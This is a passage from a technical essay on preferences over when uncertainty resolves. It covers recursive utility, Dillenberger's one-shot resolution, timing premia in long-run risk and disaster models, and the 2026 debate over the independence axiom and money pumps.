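The local utility function at p is −(x − p)². At p = 0.8, it gives rain −0.04 and dry weather −0.64, so the forecaster gains from a slightly higher chance of rain. At p = 0.2, they gain from a slightly lower one. They care about the weather being predictable, not about rain itself. If we treated the function from p = 0.8 as a fixed taste for rain and used it to value p = 0.1, we'd get −0.58. The true value is −0.09, because the forecaster would change the announcement. The fixed taste therefore ranks p = 0.1 below p = 0.8, which has a value of −0.16, when the forecaster actually prefers p = 0.1.

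Induced preferences don't always fit the Kreps–Porteus aggregator, which represents the future by one expected value. If x could be any amount of rain, the best announcement would be the mean of x, and V would be minus its variance. Computing the variance requires two expected values, those of x and x².

### Value as a function of belief

The same argument applies to sequential problems in which the agent can't see everything. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent gets observations that may only hint at the state. Its belief b gives each state s a probability b(s). A plan specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations. If following plan π from state s has expected return V_π(s), then its expected return from belief b is

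Σ b(s)V_π(s),

which is linear in b. The optimal value V*(b) is the maximum of these linear functions over all plans, so it is convex. The proof is the one for induced preferences, with plans in place of actions and states in place of outcomes.

With finitely many steps, actions and observations, there are finitely many plans, so the graph of V* consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Within each piece, the local utility function is the list of the best plan's expected returns from each state, which researchers call an alpha vector.

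For example, a robot's charger is at the left or right end of a corridor. Going to the correct end earns 10, going to the wrong end costs 20, and staying put earns nothing. If b is the probability that the charger is on the left, then

V*(b) = max(30b − 20, 0, 10 − 30b).

At b = 0.5, the robot stays put. A free sensor that is right 90 percent of the time moves its belief to 0.9 or 0.1, where the value is 7, so the sensor is worth 7. With a sensor that is right 60 percent of the time, going left at b = 0.6 would earn −2 on average, so the robot would still stay put and the sensor is worth nothing. For the forecaster, however, any news that moved the probability was worth something.

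If the same plan is best whatever the agent learns, V* is linear over the relevant beliefs, so early news has no value. This is why an agent that maximises expected return was indifferent between the button that revealed the coin early and the one that revealed the same coin late.

Convexity is a property of optimal behaviour, and a trained policy may not have it. Suppose a badly trained robot goes left whenever b is above 0.6 and right whenever b is below 0.4. With no sensor, it stays put and earns nothing. With a sensor that is right 65 percent of the time, it always moves, and its average return is 30 × 0.65 − 20 = −0.5. If that robot learned to avoid the sensor, it would seem to dislike information, but the cause would be its poor use of the information.

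### Recursion without independence

Theorists get an intrinsic preference without independence by removing the action and keeping the step-by-step calculation. Chew and Epstein (1989) started from axioms about consistency over time and attitudes to how uncertainty resolves. They could drop expected utility because, as Johnsen and Donaldson had shown, consistency alone doesn't require it. *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework* (Chew and Epstein, 1990) then showed that behaviour can be consistent over time even when the preference ordering isn't.

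Segal (1990) worked with two-stage lotteries, in which the first stage hands the agent a ticket for a second lottery. Dillenberger sets out Segal's theorem for continuous preferences over lotteries of this kind. It has three conditions:

- A larger sure prize is better.
- If all the uncertainty resolves in one stage, the agent doesn't care which stage it is (time neutrality).
- If the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, it prefers p to q as a ticket in any two-stage lottery (recursivity).

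These conditions hold if and only if the agent uses one continuous function V over ordinary lotteries at both stages. It first uses V to replace each ticket with its certainty equivalent, then uses V again to value the first-stage lottery, with those sure amounts as the prizes.

V doesn't have to be an expected utility here, but it would have to be if the agent also reduced compound lotteries. Suppose the agent prefers p to q. By recursivity, it prefers a 30 percent chance of a ticket for p to a 30 percent chance of a ticket for q when the other 70 percent is the same in both. If the agent also treats each compound lottery as equivalent to its single-stage reduction, its preferences satisfy independence. A recursive agent that violates independence must therefore treat some two-stage lotteries differently from their one-stage equivalents, whether or not someone could exploit it with a money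 pump.

Segal's agent uses the same V at both stages, so it can't prefer complete news early to complete news late. An agent that evaluates the two stages differently can have that preference. Suppose it replaces each second-stage lottery p with its certainty equivalent c(p), using preferences that need not satisfy independence, and at the first stage takes the expectation of φ(c(p)) for some increasing function φ. News splits p into several possible lotteries that average back to p, so the agent weakly prefers more news in every case if and only if φ(c(p)) is convex in the probabilities. The forecaster's value was also convex in the probabilities, but this agent has no action that news could improve. If the second-stage preferences satisfy expected utility, the condition becomes the convexity test for the Kreps–Porteus aggregator.

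When φ(c(p)) is smooth, the local version of the convexity condition is that the local utility function at any lottery never overestimates the value of another lottery. Dillenberger credits Grant, Kajii and Polak (1998, 2000) with connecting preferences over timing to an intrinsic preference for information. One of their papers deals specifically with recursive models that drop expected utility.

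### One-shot resolution and the Allais choices

Dillenberger uses Segal's conditions, including time neutrality, to study news that arrives in parts. An agent has a *preference for one-shot resolution of uncertainty* if it likes every two-stage lottery no better than the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. He connects this preference with a weaker form of independence called *negative certainty independence*. If the agent likes a lottery p at least as much as a sure amount x, then it must like a mixture of p with any third lottery at least as much as the same mixture with x in place of p. The reasoning is that mixing takes away the certainty of x, so it shouldn't make x more attractive relative to p.

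This condition allows the choices most people make between 3,000 and 4,000, which economists call Allais-type choices after Maurice Allais. It forbids the reverse pattern, which is choosing the 80 percent chance of 4,000 over the sure 3,000 but the 25 percent chance of 3,000 over the 20 percent chance of 4,000. In another experiment by Conlisk, on similar choices, 119 of 236 people violated expected utility, only 16 of them in the forbidden direction. But for losses, people's choices often conflict with the condition.

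Dillenberger's main theorem is that, given Segal's conditions, an agent prefers one-shot resolution if and only if its preferences over ordinary lotteries satisfy negative certainty independence.

Gul's (1991) model of disappointment aversion gives an example. In a simple version, a lottery's value v is the amount that solves

Σ p(x)u(x, v) = v,

where u(x, v) is x if the prize is no more than v, and v plus half the excess if it is more. This u is also a local utility function, but it depends on the lottery only through its value. Gains above what the lottery is worth count for half, so falling short hurts more than doing well helps.

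| Lottery | How it resolves | Worth in sure money |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | no uncertainty | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | one stage | 2,667 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | one stage | 429 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | one stage | 444 |
| 25% chance of a ticket with an 80% chance of 4,000 | two stages | 381 |

The agent makes the Allais-type choices. In the two-stage lottery, it first values the ticket at 2,667 and then values the first stage, a 25 percent chance of 2,667, at 381. It values the same 20 percent chance of 4,000 at 444 when the lottery has one stage. The two-stage value is lower because the agent applies the penalty for disappointment twice. It would give up about 63 of the 444 to avoid finding out in two steps, an amount Dillenberger calls the gradual resolution premium.

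One direction of the proof follows the calculation. The agent is indifferent between each ticket and its certainty equivalent, so negative certainty independence implies that replacing the certainty equivalent with the ticket can't make the mixture worse. Replacing them all gives the one-stage lottery, which must therefore be at least as good as the two-stage lottery.

In an example for the other direction, the agent uses the earlier smooth formula, E[R(x)] + ½s², at both stages. The formula is extended continuously to other amounts of money, with more always better. It values an 85 percent chance of 4,000 at 1.211, just above the 1.210 for a sure 3,000. Mixing each of them half and half with a sure 4,000 turns the gamble into a 92.5 percent chance of 4,000, valued at 1.353, and the sure 3,000 into an even chance of 3,000 or 4,000, valued at 1.355. This reverses the ranking, which breaks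 the condition. If the agent has a half chance of 4,000 and otherwise gets a ticket with an 85 percent chance of 4,000, it would rather learn the result in two steps than in one. But it prefers one-shot resolution for the 25 percent chance of an 80 percent ticket, so it has no consistent attitude to news in parts.

Dillenberger shows that this failure is common among smooth models. If V is quadratic in the probabilities, as in this formula, it satisfies negative certainty independence only if it is an expected utility. The same holds for rank-dependent utility, which reweights probabilities according to how good each prize is, and for Gul-style models in which u(x, v) has continuous and bounded second derivatives. Gul's own u avoids the result because it has a kink at x = v. So Machina's smooth approach can explain the usual Allais-type choices, but within these classes it can't combine them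 with a consistent preference for one-shot resolution.

Risk aversion is also neither sufficient nor necessary for an agent never to want to learn results in parts. Dillenberger describes agents who always dislike risk but would pay to learn some results in parts, and others who like some risks but never want to learn results that way.

The forecaster violates negative certainty independence, which implies that a mixture of two lotteries can't be worse than both of them. They value an even chance of rain below both certain rain and certain dry weather. They welcome any news that comes before the announcement, even if it is partial, because they can use it.

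Suppose a recursive agent of Segal's kind can act on what it learns. Then it prefers one-shot resolution if and only if it always likes perfect information at least as much as any other information. Perfect information lets the agent choose the best action in every state and resolves all the uncertainty in one stage. Partial information improves the agent's choices but makes it face the uncertainty in stages, so some agents can prefer no information to partial information.

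Splitting news into more parts lowers a lottery's value further. The Gul agent values a prize of 1 for heads on a single toss of a fair coin at 1/3. If the prize goes to heads in a best of three, and the agent watches each toss, the chance of winning is still one half but the value falls to 7/27, or about 0.26. An expected-value agent who thought each toss had only a one-in-three chance of heads would calculate the same value. In a best of 101, such an agent would consider a win very unlikely, and the value is below 0.001. Dillenberger proves a general version for agents who always give the better of two prizes less weight than its probability. For these agents, any lottery can be split into stages, without changing the final odds, so that its value is as close as we like to that of its worst prize.

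## How large does the preference become over many steps?

In the three-date example, an agent with relative risk aversion (RRA) of 2 would give up 7.4 percent of its consumption to learn the result of one coin toss a step sooner. An agent that lives for hundreds of steps gets news at every step. Epstein and colleagues calculated that, with preferences economists commonly use in models of the stock market, such an agent would give up between a fifth and almost a third of its lifetime consumption to get all of that news at once.

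### The thought experiment

A person faces an uncertain stream of consumption and learns each month's consumption only when that month arrives. At date 0, someone offers to reveal the whole stream at date 1 in exchange for a fixed fraction π of the person's consumption at date 0 and every later date. The person can't use the information to change anything. The timing premium is the largest π the person would accept.

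Let U₀ be the value of the stream with gradual news and U₀* its value with all the news at date 1. As in the three-date example, the person is indifferent when (1 − π)U₀* = U₀, which gives

π* = 1 − U₀/U₀*.

If π* is negative, the person prefers gradual news and would want compensation for hearing early.

Andries, Eisenbach and Schmalz (2014) point out in *Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty* that this premium mixes two comparisons, because the news comes both sooner and all at once.

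The consumption stream comes from the long-run risk model of Bansal and Yaron (2004), which economists use to explain why stocks have returned so much more than bonds. In its simpler version, consumption grows according to

log(cₜ₊₁/cₜ) = m + xₜ + σW

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + kσW′,

where W and W′ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution each month. W changes the level of consumption for good. W′ changes x, the predictable part of the growth rate, and that change fades slowly.

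Epstein and colleagues used Bansal and Yaron's monthly parameters: σ = 0.0078, k = 0.044, a = 0.979 and a discount factor β of 0.998. A typical shock to the growth rate is therefore 4.4 percent as large as a typical shock to the level, but half of it remains after 33 months.

With an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of 1, the timing premium is 20 percent at a relative risk aversion (RRA) of 7.5 and 27 percent at an RRA of 10. With an EIS of 1.5, it rises to 23 and 29 percent, or to 24 and 31 percent if the volatility of consumption also varies over time. The calculations stop at an RRA of 10 because economists usually treat that as the highest reasonable value, although some published models use higher values, which would imply larger premia.

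### Where the 27 percent comes from

When the EIS is 1, the Epstein–Zin recursion is linear in logs. Suppose each month's news shifts the log of value by a normally distributed amount with variance v. The log of the certainty equivalent is then the average log value plus αv/2, where α = 1 − RRA. When RRA is above 1, α is negative, so the extra term is a penalty for risk.

Under gradual news, the agent takes this penalty every month. Discounted back to date 0, the penalties add up to

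(αv/2)(β + β² + β³ + …) = (αv/2) · β/(1 − β).

Under early news, the agent learns everything at date 1 and takes a single penalty then. News otherwise due at date t affects consumption only from t onwards, so at date 1 it shifts the log of value by β^(t−1) times as much as it would have at date t. This shift has variance β^(2(t−1))v, and these variances sum to v/(1 − β²) over all dates. Discounted by one month, the penalty is (αv/2) · β/(1 − β²).

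The average log value is the same in both cases, so subtracting one penalty from the other gives

log(1 − π*) = (α/2) · v · β²/(1 − β²).

Early news helps because discounting shrinks each shock before the agent applies its risk aversion, just as in the three-date example. The penalty depends on the square of the shock, so it shrinks by a factor of β² per month instead of β. When β is close to 1, early news removes about half of the total penalty.

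It remains to find v. A shock to the level of consumption moves the log of value one for one, which contributes σ². A shock to the growth rate adds kσ to the next month's growth, a times that to the following month's, and so on. Its discounted effect is kσ(β + aβ² + a²β³ + …) = kσβ/(1 − aβ). Therefore

v = σ²[1 + k²β²/(1 − aβ)²].

At an RRA of 10, α is −9. Without the persistent component, v is σ², or 0.0000608, and β²/(1 − β²) is about 249. This gives log(1 − π*) = −4.5 × 0.0000608 × 249 = −0.068, a premium of 6.6 percent. With the persistent component, kβ/(1 − aβ) is 1.91, so a typical shock to the growth rate moves the agent's value almost twice as much as a typical shock to the level. The term in square brackets becomes 1 + 1.91² = 4.66, log(1 − π*) becomes −0.318, and the premium is 27 percent. Andries and colleagues derive the same formula as a special case of a more general model.

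### Other risks and other preferences

Epstein and colleagues repeated the exercise for other consumption streams. The last column shows how much the agent would give up to remove all risk, not just to learn the outcomes early.

| Consumption stream | RRA | EIS | Timing premium | Price of removing all risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1 | 20% or 27% | 38% or 48% |
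| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 23% or 29% | 48% or 56% |
| Long-run risk, varying volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 24% or 31% | 48% or 57% |
| Independent growth | 7.5 or 10 | 1 | 5.6% or 7.8% | not given |
| Independent growth | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 6.8% or 9.5% | not given |
| Independent disasters | 4 | 2 | 18% | 29% |
| Disasters, constant probability | 3 | 1 | 22% | 46% |
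| Disasters, persistent probability | 3 | 1 | 42% | 65% |

With independent growth and an RRA of 10, the premium is roughly 7 to 10 percent. This is slightly above the 6.6 percent from the formula at an EIS of 1, partly because the monthly variance is higher, at 0.00007. The premium also depends heavily on the EIS. At an RRA of 5, it is 4.3 percent with an EIS of 1.5, zero with an EIS of 0.2 and −0.8 percent with an EIS of 0.1. A low EIS would eliminate the large premia, but in the standard long-run risk model it also leads to wrong predictions about interest rates.

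The disaster models produce high premia with much lower risk aversion. In Barro's (2009) version, a disaster has a 1.7 percent chance of occurring each year and cuts consumption by 29 percent on average. Wachter (2013) lets the probability of disaster change gradually, so one dangerous year tends to follow another. When Epstein and colleagues held Wachter's probability constant, the premium fell from 42 to 22 percent.

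Persistent volatility can have an even larger effect. Bansal, Kiku and Yaron (2012) calibrated the long-run risk model with changes in volatility that last much longer. Epstein and colleagues' algorithm could not solve the model under that calibration, but Andries and colleagues report a timing premium of 85 percent.

In the long-run risk model, learning about risk late seems to account for less of the harm from risk than the two-thirds to three-quarters that Epstein and colleagues report. Their ratio compares the value of the stream with early news to the value of a riskless stream, so it measures the value left after the agent bears early-resolving risk. At an RRA of 10 and an EIS of 1, removing all risk raises the log of value by 0.65, while early news raises it by 0.31, or 48 percent of the total. The same calculation gives between 40 and 48 percent across their long-run risk cases.

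Changing the consumption stream can also change the estimate of risk aversion. Pidkuyko, Rossi and Schenk-Hoppé (2019), in *The Resolution of Long-Run Risk*, added durable goods to the model and fitted it to American data from 1952 to 2014. They found a timing premium of 11 percent and a premium of 16 percent for removing all risk. They attribute the drop to the partial insurance that durable goods provide, since a household can keep driving its old car in bad times. But their estimated RRA is only 1.86, which gives a timing premium of about 3 percent in the formula above with the original stream and an EIS of 1. Lower risk aversion therefore probably explains more of the drop than the insurance does.

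Changing how the agent treats risk can raise or lower the premium. With Gul's disappointment aversion, the penalty for a small risk grows with its standard deviation rather than its variance. Independent shocks that arrive together partly cancel before the penalty applies, which reduces a penalty based on standard deviation much more than one based on variance. At β = 0.998, learning all the outcomes at once removes about 97 percent of the penalty, compared with half for the Epstein–Zin agent.

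Epstein and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent under independent growth and an EIS of 1. If both agents put the same value on one month's risk, disappointment aversion roughly doubles the premium. If they put the same value on the whole lifetime's risk when it resolves at once, disappointment aversion makes −log(1 − π*) about 30 times larger, so a premium of 0.9 percent at an RRA of 2 becomes about 23 percent. The disappointment-averse agent, like Segal's, doesn't care when a single gamble over later consumption resolves, so its whole premium comes from disliking news that arrives in parts.

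Andries and colleagues get smaller premia by making the agent more averse to risks that resolve at the next step than to later ones. Hearing everything at date 1 turns all the distant risks into near ones, which the agent dislikes more. If its relative risk aversion is 10 for near risks and 8 for distant ones, the premium under their formula falls from 27 to 16 percent. The premium reaches zero when risk aversion for distant risks is about 5.5, and below that the agent prefers to wait. However, the agent is no longer dynamically consistent, because it will treat a distant risk differently once it gets close. Extra impatience about the first step has less effect. Lowering only that step's discount factor to 0.8 reduces the premium from 27 to 22.5 percent.

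We can't always tell from asset prices which of these preferences is right. Kubler and colleagues show that with independent growth, a model with no timing premium can produce exactly the same asset returns as Epstein–Zin utility.

### What a longer horizon does

None of these papers isolates the effect of the horizon, but the formula for an EIS of 1 makes it easy to calculate. The figures in this subsection are new calculations, not published results. They assume an RRA of 10 (so α = −9) and shocks to log consumption with a standard deviation s of 0.1 per step. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − β), which is 10 steps at β = 0.9 and 100 steps at β = 0.99.

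If shocks are independent and permanent, each one moves the log of value by its full size, so v = s² and

log(1 − π*) = (α/2) · s²β²/(1 − β²).

The premium is 17.5 percent at β = 0.9 and 89 percent at β = 0.99.

Now suppose each shock lasts only one step, after which consumption returns to normal. Consumption at a single step has a weight of only 1 − β in the log of value, so v = (1 − β)²s² and

log(1 − π*) = (α/2) · s²β²(1 − β)/(1 + β).

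The premium is 0.19 percent at β = 0.9 and falls to 0.02 percent at β = 0.99.

An agent with a longer horizon has more shocks to learn about, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − β). If the shocks are permanent, each matters just as much at any horizon, so the premium grows with the number of shocks. If each shock lasts only one step, it is a smaller part of a longer life, and the variance it contributes falls with the square of 1 − β. This outweighs the larger number of shocks, so the premium shrinks.

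Many risks are somewhere in between. In the fourth column below, 90 percent of each shock to the level of consumption carries over to the next step.

| β | Effective horizon | Shock lasts one step | 90% carries over | Shock is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.37% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.19% | 5.2% | 17.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.02% | 1.8% | 89% |

A shock that fades slowly is almost as bad as a permanent one over a short horizon, but over a long enough horizon it fades and the timing premium comes back down. A designer who knows only that an agent acts for hundreds of steps therefore can't tell whether its premium is huge or negligible.

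Dividing the same stretch of time into more steps has little effect on the premium. Suppose we split each step of the permanent-shock example with β = 0.9 into ten, and keep the discounting and total variance over the original step the same. The premium rises only from 17.5 to 19.0 percent, because the "next step" now comes sooner. The premium grows when each shock has a longer future to affect.

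### Early news and correlated payoffs

Persistence also makes payoffs rise and fall together. Skiadas's coin gambles showed that an agent can dislike this but still welcome the early news that comes with it. In *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Stanca (2023) asks whether the dislike or the appeal of early news is stronger.

Stanca writes recursive utility as

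Vₜ = u(cₜ) + βφ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)]),

where u determines the EIS and φ determines the agent's attitude to risk about future value. Suppose an agent with φ(x) = −1/x and no discounting gets utility of 4 or 1, with equal odds, at each of two dates. It can face three versions of this risk:

| How the coins work | Certainty equivalent of total utility |
|---|---|
| One coin at the first date decides both payoffs | 3.20 |
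| A separate coin for each date, tossed on that date | 3.55 |
| A separate coin for each date, both tossed at the first date | 3.90 |

The top and bottom versions both reveal everything at the first date, so the difference of 0.70 between them is the value of hedging, since separate coins can offset each other. Tossing the second coin later lowers the value to the agent by 0.35. The agent still prefers separate coins on separate dates to one coin, because it values hedging more than learning the outcome early.

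Stanca's general definition of correlation aversion starts with independent payoffs at two dates, then raises the probability that the second payoff repeats the first without changing the odds at either date. Stanca proves that this change always makes the first payoff more informative about the second. An agent is *correlation averse* if, despite the added information, it never prefers the more correlated lottery to the one before the change.

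The main theorem applies to any φ for which the agent likes early news for every u and β. Agents with such a φ are correlation averse for every u and β if and only if φ is concave and its relative risk aversion, −xφ″(x)/φ′(x), never falls as x rises. This ratio measures aversion to risk in future value, not in consumption. Stanca's version of Epstein–Zin utility, with ρ > 0 and α ≤ ρ, meets the condition because φ has constant relative risk aversion of 1 − α/ρ.

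A preference for early news requires the agent's absolute risk aversion, −φ″(x)/φ′(x), to fall or stay constant as value rises. The theorem's condition limits how fast it can fall. For example, it falls too fast when φ is changed to −1/(x − 1), which makes the agent treat values just above 1 as very bad. Suppose the lower payoff is also changed to 1.1. With separate coins, the agent evaluates the second coin on its own, with an even chance of getting only 1.1. With one coin, it adds the two payoffs before judging the risk, so the worst result is 2.2. One coin is now worth 3.05 and separate coins are worth 2.98, so the agent chooses the correlated payoffs to get the early news.

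An agent can also be correlation averse without caring about timing. For example, with φ(x) = −exp(−x) and no discounting, Stanca's measure of the preference for early news is exactly zero. In Epstein–Zin utility, raising risk aversion strengthens both correlation aversion and the preference for early news, so the two can't vary freely. Stanca proposes adding a constant inside φ, which partly separates them and allows high risk aversion with only a weak preference for early news.

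Stanca measures correlation aversion by the fraction of consumption the agent would give up to remove persistence from the long-run risk model (a = 0 instead of 0.979). This persistence premium is about 30 percent at an RRA of 7.5 and 39 percent at an RRA of 10, both with an EIS of 1. Setting a to 0 also makes growth slightly less volatile in the long run, but correcting for that barely changes the result.

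These premia exceed the same agents' timing premia of 20 and 27 percent, even though the timing premium covers all the risk in the stream, not only the persistent part. Persistence increases v, the variance of each month's news about lifetime value. At an RRA of 10, that increase lowers the log of the agent's value by 0.50 when news arrives gradually. Hearing everything next month would recover only 0.25, because early news can't make correlated payoffs offset each other.

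## Is it rational to care about timing alone?

An agent that gives up 27 percent of its consumption for news it can't use looks easy to exploit. To decide whether it is irrational, we can ask which principle of rational choice it breaks, and whether breaking that principle lets someone take its money for nothing. Four principles are in dispute:

| Condition | What it requires | Kreps–Porteus agent |
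|---|---|---|
| Independence at each date | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, through a draw on the same date, leaves their ranking unchanged | Keeps it |
| Dynamic consistency | Later preferences agree with the earlier plan | Keeps it |
| Forward-looking choice | A choice depends only on what can still happen | Keeps it |
| Reduction across dates | A gamble spread over several dates is worth the same as a gamble on one date with the same final probabilities | Drops it |

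Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* calls the third condition Consequentialism (unrelated to the ethical theory) and the fourth Reduction. A Kreps–Porteus agent drops only Reduction, so the dispute is about whether a rational agent must reduce compound lotteries whose stages resolve at different dates.

### Hammond's argument for independence

Peter Hammond's 1988 argument is probably the best case for independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Ihor, summarises it as showing that dynamic consistency and forward-looking choice together imply independence. Bradley and Stefánsson give a version in which reduction is a separate premise.

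Suppose an agent prefers f to g if some event happens, and also prefers f to g if it doesn't, but prefers g to f overall. The argument then has three steps:

1. Before the agent learns about the event, it compares a plan to choose f in either case with a plan to choose g in either case. By reduction, it values each plan as it would value f or g overall, so it plans to choose g.
2. The agent learns whether the event happened. It now looks only at what can still happen, so it chooses f.
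3. It has abandoned its plan, whichever way the event turned out.

An agent that satisfies all three conditions therefore can't have these preferences. But the first step relies on reduction, because the plan has a stage at which the agent learns something, and f and g, taken as a whole, have no such stage.

The agent with the squared aggregator, W(z, v) = z + v², gets nothing at date 0 and receives any payoff at date 1. A fair coin lands at date 0, and after tails the agent gets nothing. After heads, it chooses between a sure 5 and a second fair coin, landing at date 1, that pays 9 or nothing. The sure 5 is worth 5² = 25 and the second coin is worth 4.5² = 20.25, so the agent takes the 5. Before the first coin lands, the plan to take the 5 is worth half of 25, or 12.5, and the plan to take the second coin is worth half of 20.25, or about 10.1. The agent therefore plans to take the 5 and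 still wants to after heads.

Suppose we make this agent reduce across dates, so that the two coins become a single one-in-four chance of 9. If that draw resolves at date 0, it is worth 81/4 = 20.25, which beats the 12.5 for an even chance of 5. The agent would plan to gamble but then take the sure 5 after heads, as Hammond's argument predicts. But we caused this inconsistency by treating a coin that lands at date 1 as if it landed at date 0.

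A commenter on the LessWrong post offered an independent reason to reduce compound gambles. They argued that a half chance of an even gamble between an apple and a banana must count as a 25 percent chance of each, because otherwise the agent cares about the gambling itself and not only the final consequences. This is compelling for someone who cares only about final payoffs, but it can't persuade someone who also cares about the wait, since whether the wait matters is the point in dispute. Bradley and Stefánsson make a similar complaint about critics who treat sensitivity to timing as evidence of irrationality.

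Their own defence of timing preferences applies only when the person still has a choice to make. They describe someone who tosses a coin to decide fairly which of two people gets a good. To be fair, this person should settle who gets the good on heads before seeing how the coin lands, and so has a reason to avoid early news. That seems right, but in the original coin example nobody makes any choice after the start, so the fairness argument gives no reason to prefer either toss.

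### Can a seller charge twice for the same news?

In a comment on the LessWrong post, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the usual definition of a money pump. An agent is money-pumped if it pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The new, unpublished calculations below apply that test to timing preferences.

In the three-date example, an agent with RRA of 2 values the early toss at 1.265 and the late toss at 1.171. A seller can therefore charge it up to 7.4 percent of its consumption to move the toss from date 2 to date 1. To sell the early toss again, the seller must first persuade the agent to go back to the late one. The agent would want 8.0 percent more consumption for that, and because 8.0 percent of its reduced consumption equals what it paid, the seller makes no profit.

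The seller can't earn more by moving the toss earlier in two steps instead of one. Suppose there is another date with consumption of 1, so that the coin is tossed at date 3 and decides consumption on that date. The agent will pay up to 3.8 percent to move the toss to date 2, and then up to 2.6 percent of what remains to move it to date 1. The total is 6.3 percent, which is also the most it would pay to move the toss directly from date 3 to date 1.

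These results don't depend on the specific numbers. At any date the agent gives each position a single value and accepts only trades that don't lower that value, so no series of trades can return the agent to the same position with less consumption. Waiting doesn't help the seller either, because a dynamically consistent agent won't later want to reverse a trade that was part of its plan. The seller can charge again for different news when a new risk arises.

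After buying the news, the agent consumes 7.4 percent less whether the coin lands heads or tails. This is a waste if only consumption counts, but it isn't incoherent. Someone who buys a concert ticket also ends up with less money whatever happens, and we don't call them incoherent. The objection has to be that early news isn't worth having, which is a claim about value, not consistency.

A large timing premium is still a practical weakness, because someone who controls the news could delay it and then charge for releasing it. This kind of extortion works on any agent that values something another party can withhold, but an agent that would pay 27 percent for useless news is unusually vulnerable to it.

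### Is timing part of the outcome?

A common defence is to include timing in the description of the outcome. Receiving 9 after a day of not knowing is then a different outcome from receiving 9 after a day of knowing, and it isn't surprising that an agent values them differently. Thornley makes the same move for Allais-type choices. Someone who gets nothing after having only a 1 percent chance of it may feel extra disappointment, so their outcome differs from that of someone who expected nothing. Described this way, the usual choices don't violate independence.

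Ihor replied that this defence works for any behaviour. If we can always redefine the outcome to include whatever drove the choice, no pattern of choices could violate independence, and the axiom could no longer guide anyone's choices. He is criticising independence as applied to tangible outcomes such as money or years of life.

Adding only the date of the news to the description of each outcome isn't enough to turn a Kreps–Porteus agent into an ordinary expected utility maximiser. With the squared aggregator, a chance q of winning 9 is worth 81q if the draw happens at date 0 and 81q² if it happens at date 1. Late chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 are as good as early chances of 1/16, 4/16 and 9/16. If the agent maximised the expected utility of payoff-and-date pairs, equal steps in the late chance would match equal steps in the early chance. Instead, the two late steps of 1/4 match early steps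 of 3/16 and 5/16.

To save expected utility, we would also have to add to each outcome's description the probability the agent had in mind while it waited. But "9, after waiting with a half chance" occurs only in gambles with a half chance of 9. Gambles with different odds would then share no outcomes, and independence would barely constrain preferences among them. Ihor's objection applies fully to that description.

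The Kreps–Porteus theory lets an agent care about when uncertainty is resolved, but it still rules out many preferences. It requires independence for draws on the same date and consistency between dates. For instance, it rules out the preferences of a student who wants every result early but doesn't want results in parts.

### The 2026 debate about dropping independence

Ihor's main conclusion is that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. The earlier game with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000 illustrates the alternatives to independence. The player has only a one in four chance of reaching a choice. Beforehand, they plan to take the 80 percent chance of 4,000, but if they reach the choice, they want the sure 3,000.

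Under *resolute choice*, which Edward McClennen developed in 1990, the player picks the best plan for the whole game and sticks to it, so they take the risky option. They give up forward-looking choice, because their choice depends on parts of the game that are already over. Under *sophisticated choice*, the player works backwards. They foresee that they will take the sure 3,000, so they treat the whole game as a 25 percent chance of 3,000.

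One of Thornley's four objections was that sophisticated choosers can still fall for a money pump, as the term is usually defined. The player in this game prefers a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000, so they would pay a small fee at the start to have someone remove the sure 3,000, even though they could have taken the risky option for free. Ihor accepted the objection and amended the post.

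Thornley cited Johan Gustafsson's argument against resolute choice. When the moment comes, a resolute chooser either acts against their own preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed their preferences, which doesn't defend the original ones. Ihor answered that an agent's preferences can be about its whole trajectory and so never change along the way. His example, from ergodicity economics, was an agent that maximises the growth rate of its wealth over time. One commenter objected that maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth leads to the same choices and satisfies independence, which Ihor denied. Another objected that every dynamically consistent agent sticks to its plan, so Ihor needed a case where an agent looking only forward would choose something else.

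Bradley and Stefánsson describe such a case. An impartial person can give a good to Robbie, or toss a coin to decide whether Bobbie or a third person gets it, with a small loss to whoever wins. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to Robbie would avoid the loss, but it would also take back the fair chance that the toss gave the other two. The impartial person therefore still wants to follow the plan and give the good to the winner. They are resolute without acting against their preferences, because they care about something that happened earlier.

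Thornley also objected that some of the theories Ihor cites as rejecting independence, such as prospect theory, only describe how people behave, and that disappointment can explain Allais-type choices. Ihor answered the point about descriptive theories by saying it is significant that so many separate research programmes relax the same axiom. This is weak evidence about rationality, since a theory of how people behave has to relax any axiom that people break.

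The post also builds on a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, a decision theory researcher. Garrabrant wrote that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that after making an observation, an agent stops caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently. An *updateless* agent still cares about those worlds. It chooses a policy for all possible observations at once and judges that policy as a whole. One commenter replied that such an agent could still satisfy independence when it chooses between policies.

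The debate does not deal with timing preferences, and its arguments support them less than one might expect. Ihor presents Hammond's argument with two premises, so there seem to be only two ways to keep preferences that violate independence. If reduction is stated as a third premise, an agent can reject it and keep the other two, as Kreps and Porteus's agent does. That agent always wants to follow its original plan, so resolute and sophisticated choice lead to the same behaviour, and Thornley's objections to these approaches don't apply.

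Garrabrant's point doesn't help justify a timing preference either. A Kreps–Porteus agent stops caring about branches that didn't happen, and an updateless agent that ranks policies only by the probabilities of their payoffs would be indifferent between the early and late coins. The debate gives good reasons to doubt that violating independence always makes an agent exploitable, but it leaves open whether useless news is worth paying for.

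### Planning and anxiety

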